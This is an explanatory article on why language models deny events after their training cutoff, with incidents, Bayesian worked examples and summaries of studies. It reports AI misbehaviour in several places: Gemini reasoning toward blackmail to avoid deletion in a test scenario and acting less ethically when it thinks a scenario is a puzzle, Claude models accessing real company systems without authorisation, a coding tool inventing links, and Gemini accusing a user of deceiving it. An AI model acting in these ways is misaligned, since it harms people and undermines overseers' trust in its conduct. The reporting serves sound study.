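A language model's training data end at a date called its knowledge cutoff, but people go on using the model long afterwards. Some later events look very unlikely from the training data alone. A language model never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, so in principle it can accept any true report, but widely used models have flatly denied recent events and dismissed the evidence for them.

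### Two denials

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 one day before its release on 18 November 2025. The model's training data ran only through 2024, and at first it had no internet connection. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it dismissed his repeated attempts to prove this and suggested that he was deliberately misleading it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date and apologised once it could look things up online. It also wrote, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now," as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

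On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, the magazine WIRED asked four chatbots why. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make this mistake.

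The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff in September 2024, and WIRED described the error as expected behaviour. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames the earlier error on a failure to search. Searches take time and computing power, so chatbots run them only for some questions, and the companies don't disclose how the chatbots choose which ones.

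Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it. If surprising questions tend to look fraudulent, a system like this will check them least, even though they most need checking.

### Search results taken for fiction

A model can also find the right evidence and still treat it as unreal. In February 2026, a user of Gemini 3 Pro published parts of the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini searched and correctly named Pete Hegseth. But its reasoning described the search results as "alternate reality or satire", because they had dates in 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. For another question, it wrote that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it. It treated the date given in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence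 of a test. The user found that Gemini still nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

Some responses elsewhere were unreasonable. In the forum post *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes asking Google's coding tool to convert a website to a simpler text format. The tool offered to add reference links, but it invented them and none worked. It then explained that it had assumed 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user current, working links.

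In May 2025, Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its search results, said it was still 2024. Futurism's *What Year Is It?* reports that Google soon fixed the answer. In early 2026, Futurism found AI Overviews that said 2027 was not next year. One gave the current year as 2025. Another correctly gave it as 2026 but said next year was 2028, which is a counting error rather than a rejection of the current date.

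### How much should a report count?

Bayes' rule shows when doubt is reasonable. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and a report of it would appear with probability 0.9 if it had happened. If the report is one user's claim, it might also appear with probability 1 in 100 if the event hadn't happened. A true report then has probability 0.00009 and a false one 0.009999, so the posterior is

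0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

If many independent news organisations report the event, the probability that they would all do so when it hasn't happened might be 1 in 10 million. The posterior is then about 99.9 per cent. With these figures, a model should doubt the user and believe the news. If the prior were zero, the posterior would be zero whether the report came from the user or the news.

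A few sources are enough to make the reported event very likely. If each source is as unreliable as the user but they err independently, the posterior is 45 per cent after two reports, 98.6 per cent after three and 99.98 per cent after four.

If the model assigns some probability to being in a simulation, it can't treat the sources as independent, because one person could have made them all up. If it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to somebody having invented a whole page of search results to report this event, the probability of a false report is at least 1 in 1,000. The posterior then can't rise above about 8 per cent, however many outlets appear on the page.

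That figure is probably too pessimistic, because a forger could have invented many other stories. If 1 page in 1,000 is forged, and forgers would choose this story 1 time in 1,000, the probability of this forgery is one in a million. The posterior is then about 98.9 per cent. To keep doubting the page, the model would need a reason to think a forger would pick this story.

### Time since training

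The prior also depends on how much time the model thinks has passed. Data that end in September 2024 show Maduro in office. If a model takes that month to be the present, it should consider it almost impossible that he has already lost power to a US raid. If it allows for 16 more months, it has to add up the chance of a capture in each of them. With an illustrative chance of 1 in 500 per month, the total is

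1 − (499/500)^16 ≈ 3.2 per cent.

The table uses the same two kinds of report as before.

| Prior probability of the event | After one user's claim | After many independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| 3.2% | 75% | over 99.99% |

Suppose a model thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that any time has passed, and considers the capture impossible if none has. Its prior for the capture is then about 0.3 per cent, and one user's claim raises it to 22 per cent. The claim also raises the probability that time has passed from 10 to 30 per cent, so the model would find the next surprising report easier to believe.

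The year is a simpler case than the capture. Developers usually release a model months after its training ends, and people then use it for months more. So even before it gets any evidence, a model should predict that the date is well after its cutoff. For a model whose data end in 2024, a user's statement that it is 2025 is close to what it should have predicted. One person's word should therefore have been enough for Gemini 3 to accept the year.

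### Do models know when their data end?

To estimate how much time has passed, a model needs to know its own cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about events between 2021 and 2025 that nobody could have answered before news media reported them. They scored each answer for accuracy, used a statistical method to find the dates at which a model's scores suddenly dropped, and compared these dates with the cutoffs stated by the developers and the models themselves.

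| Model | Model's own answer | Developer's date | Last drop in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | Late 2023 | November 2024 | Around the end of 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Many models gave dates that were too early, sometimes by years. This error does little harm if the model accounts for the time that has passed since that date, because it will only predict more change, but it does more harm if the model treats the date as the present.

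A single cutoff date can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell on questions about February 2023 and again on questions about December 2024, and it declined to answer nearly half the questions about the period in between. The technology magazine Stuff reports that Anthropic now gives two dates for Claude, one for when its knowledge is most complete and reliable and a later one for the end of its training data.

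The models were instructed to write "I don't know" when they didn't know an answer, but they differed in how often they did so for questions beyond their data. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 per cent of questions, while GPT-OSS-120B declined 32 per cent and the small Gemma 3-4B only 13 per cent. Some models can therefore recognise questions beyond their knowledge, at least when instructed to say so. WIRED's question included no such instruction and stated the capture as a fact.

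### Forecasts before and after the news

The denials are anecdotes that people share because they are funny, so experiments give a better idea of how models usually respond to new information. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, collected yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They paired questions that had at least 100 forecasts with news items, which gave 1,613 pairs. Each model estimated an event's probability without the news and then with it. They compared the change in the model's estimate with the change in the human forecasts over the same period.

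In tests of six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the models' stated confidence moved in the same direction as the human forecast in 22 to 35 per cent of cases, counting "no change" as a third direction. Random guessing would match the direction a third of the time. On average, every model was further from the human forecast after the news than before it.

The models did better when asked only whether the news should move a forecast up, down or not at all. The best model then agreed with the human forecasters 49 per cent of the time. Giving it every news item since the question opened, instead of just the latest, lowered its agreement to 44 per cent.

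Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models react too weakly. The evidence for this is mixed, because their main measures of error don't distinguish overreaction from underreaction. The models also had to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, a scale too coarse to record a move from 60 to 65 per cent. An automatic search selected the news items, so some may not be what changed the forecasters' minds. The study tested small models on ordinary news, so it provides little evidence about how the largest models respond to news that seems impossible.

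### Making a model believe what the prompt says

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, studied the opposite problem of getting a model to believe false statements. They wanted the model to accept any statement placed in a special tag in its prompt, so that researchers could test how it behaves when it holds false beliefs. Their examples include the statements that New York City is the capital of Canada and that it is in the Himalayas.

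Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents. Each document treated one false statement as true and came after a tag containing that statement. The researchers then put new statements in the tag and asked the model questions that depended on them. They counted the model as believing a statement only if it acted on the statement without mentioning the prompt as its source.

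By this measure, the original model believed 9 per cent of the new statements on simple questions. The figure was 65 per cent after training on 100 statements and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The original model often went along with a statement while noting where it came from, so the 9 per cent understates how often it accepted them. In a separate test with 80 statements, it acted on them in 30 per cent of its answers, but in only 8 per cent without citing the prompt.

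The trained model's beliefs were less firm than those of models trained on one particular statement, and it abandoned them more often when a user told it twice that it was wrong. It also did worse with statements about events after its cutoff, such as CERN announcing a new fundamental force in March 2026. Nothing in its training data directly contradicted these statements, but it tended to attribute them to the prompt instead of presenting them as its own knowledge. A model can therefore avoid presenting a report as its own knowledge even without any particular reason to think the report false.

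### Accepting surprises without accepting hoaxes

A model that believed every surprising report would be easy to deceive. In a million occasions on which a user might report the earlier event with a prior of 1 in 10,000, the event would have happened on 100, and users would report it on 90 of those. Users would also report it on about 9,999 of the 999,900 occasions when it hadn't happened. A model that believed all these reports would be wrong about 111 times for every time it was right. A model that denied them all would be right 99 per cent of the time, but would reject every true report.

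Models reject some true reports and accept some false ones. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation about fake content and false claims, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

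Search eases the trade-off between believing the user and denying the event, because the model can look for sources whose errors are independent of the user's. Stuff calls search a patch instead of a fix, since it works only if the model decides to use it. Deciding whether to search is hardest when nothing looks out of date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in workers' blood called for action. It relied on old US standards and apparently had no information about a stricter EU limit from February 2024. Its answer didn't indicate that its information might be old.

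Developers can also put the current date in the prompt. This should help a model that accepts the prompt as true, but Gemini's reasoning shows that a model that suspects deception can treat the date as part of it.

A reader of that reasoning also suggested training models to expect their knowledge to go out of date. The training material would explain that search results will surprise a model as much as the news surprises someone who has spent months in a cave. This training would raise the model's prior for every event after its cutoff at once, whereas search corrects one false belief at a time. It would also give the model a better explanation than forgery for results dated after the cutoff.

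Sutradhar and Roger's tag could in principle also carry true updates, but anyone able to write in the tag could then implant false beliefs. The researchers regard their method as a research tool, not for models in public use.

### Real situations taken for tests

Suspecting a test isn't foolish, because developers often test models with invented scenarios. Suppose a model thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is in a test. Suppose also that tests include a certain kind of strange event 1 time in 100, and real life only 1 time in 10,000. On seeing the event, the model should raise the probability of a test to

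0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 92 per cent.

The calculation is sound if the figures are accurate, but it makes a model most likely to mistake reality for a test when something rare and important has happened.

The consequences depend on what kind of test the model thinks it is in. A team at Google DeepMind studied Gemini in three sets of invented scenarios, including one in which an AI system can avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. A second language model read Gemini's reasoning and recorded how Gemini interpreted each scenario. Gemini acted unethically less often than it did overall when it thought the scenario was a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a role-play. In one case, it reasoned that blackmail was the solution to a "classic puzzle setup".

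The team cautions that these are correlations, so the interpretation may not have caused the behaviour. The scenarios were fictional, so Gemini was right to doubt them, but it might treat a real situation as a puzzle in the same way.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during tests. The test instructions wrongly said that everything was simulated, so the false belief came from them rather than from the models' own doubts about the world. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) covers the first three cases and reports that the three models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

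### Does a denial mean a probability near zero?

A model's flat denial of an event doesn't show how low a probability it gives that event. If a model outputs whichever answer it gives the higher probability, it will write "that didn't happen" whether it puts the event's probability at 40 per cent or one in a million. The confident tone may come from training in how to phrase answers.

The recoveries suggest that the models' probabilities weren't zero. Gemini 3 accepted the year after a search, and an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't move from zero on evidence to which it gave positive probability. The recoveries don't prove this, because an agent that replaces its whole model after a surprise, as in Ortoleva's rule, can move from zero. ChatGPT's recovery is even weaker evidence. The Tow Center asked its question two days after WIRED, and the first answer apparently came without a search,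 so it shows what the model answered from memory rather than how it would have weighed the news reports.

A model's answer can also suggest that it accepted a report when it did not. Gemini named the right Secretary of War, but its reasoning treated the sources as satire.

Researchers can ask a model for a probability or calculate one from the probabilities it assigns to words, but Yuan and colleagues found both methods poorly calibrated against human forecasts. The second method also doesn't isolate the model's estimate of the event's likelihood, because the probability of the words "that didn't happen" depends partly on how the model usually phrases answers.

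A third method is to look inside the model. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it is inclined towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up as the model processed answers based on a statement in the tag. In the original model, these words came up much more for false statements than when the prompt contained no statement. In the trained model, false statements looked like true ones on this measure.

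The lens reveals doubts that a model doesn't express, and it could help to separate a model that disbelieves a report from one that merely repeats a stock denial. But it measures associations with words, which don't show whether the model gives a report a probability of 1 per cent or one in a billion.
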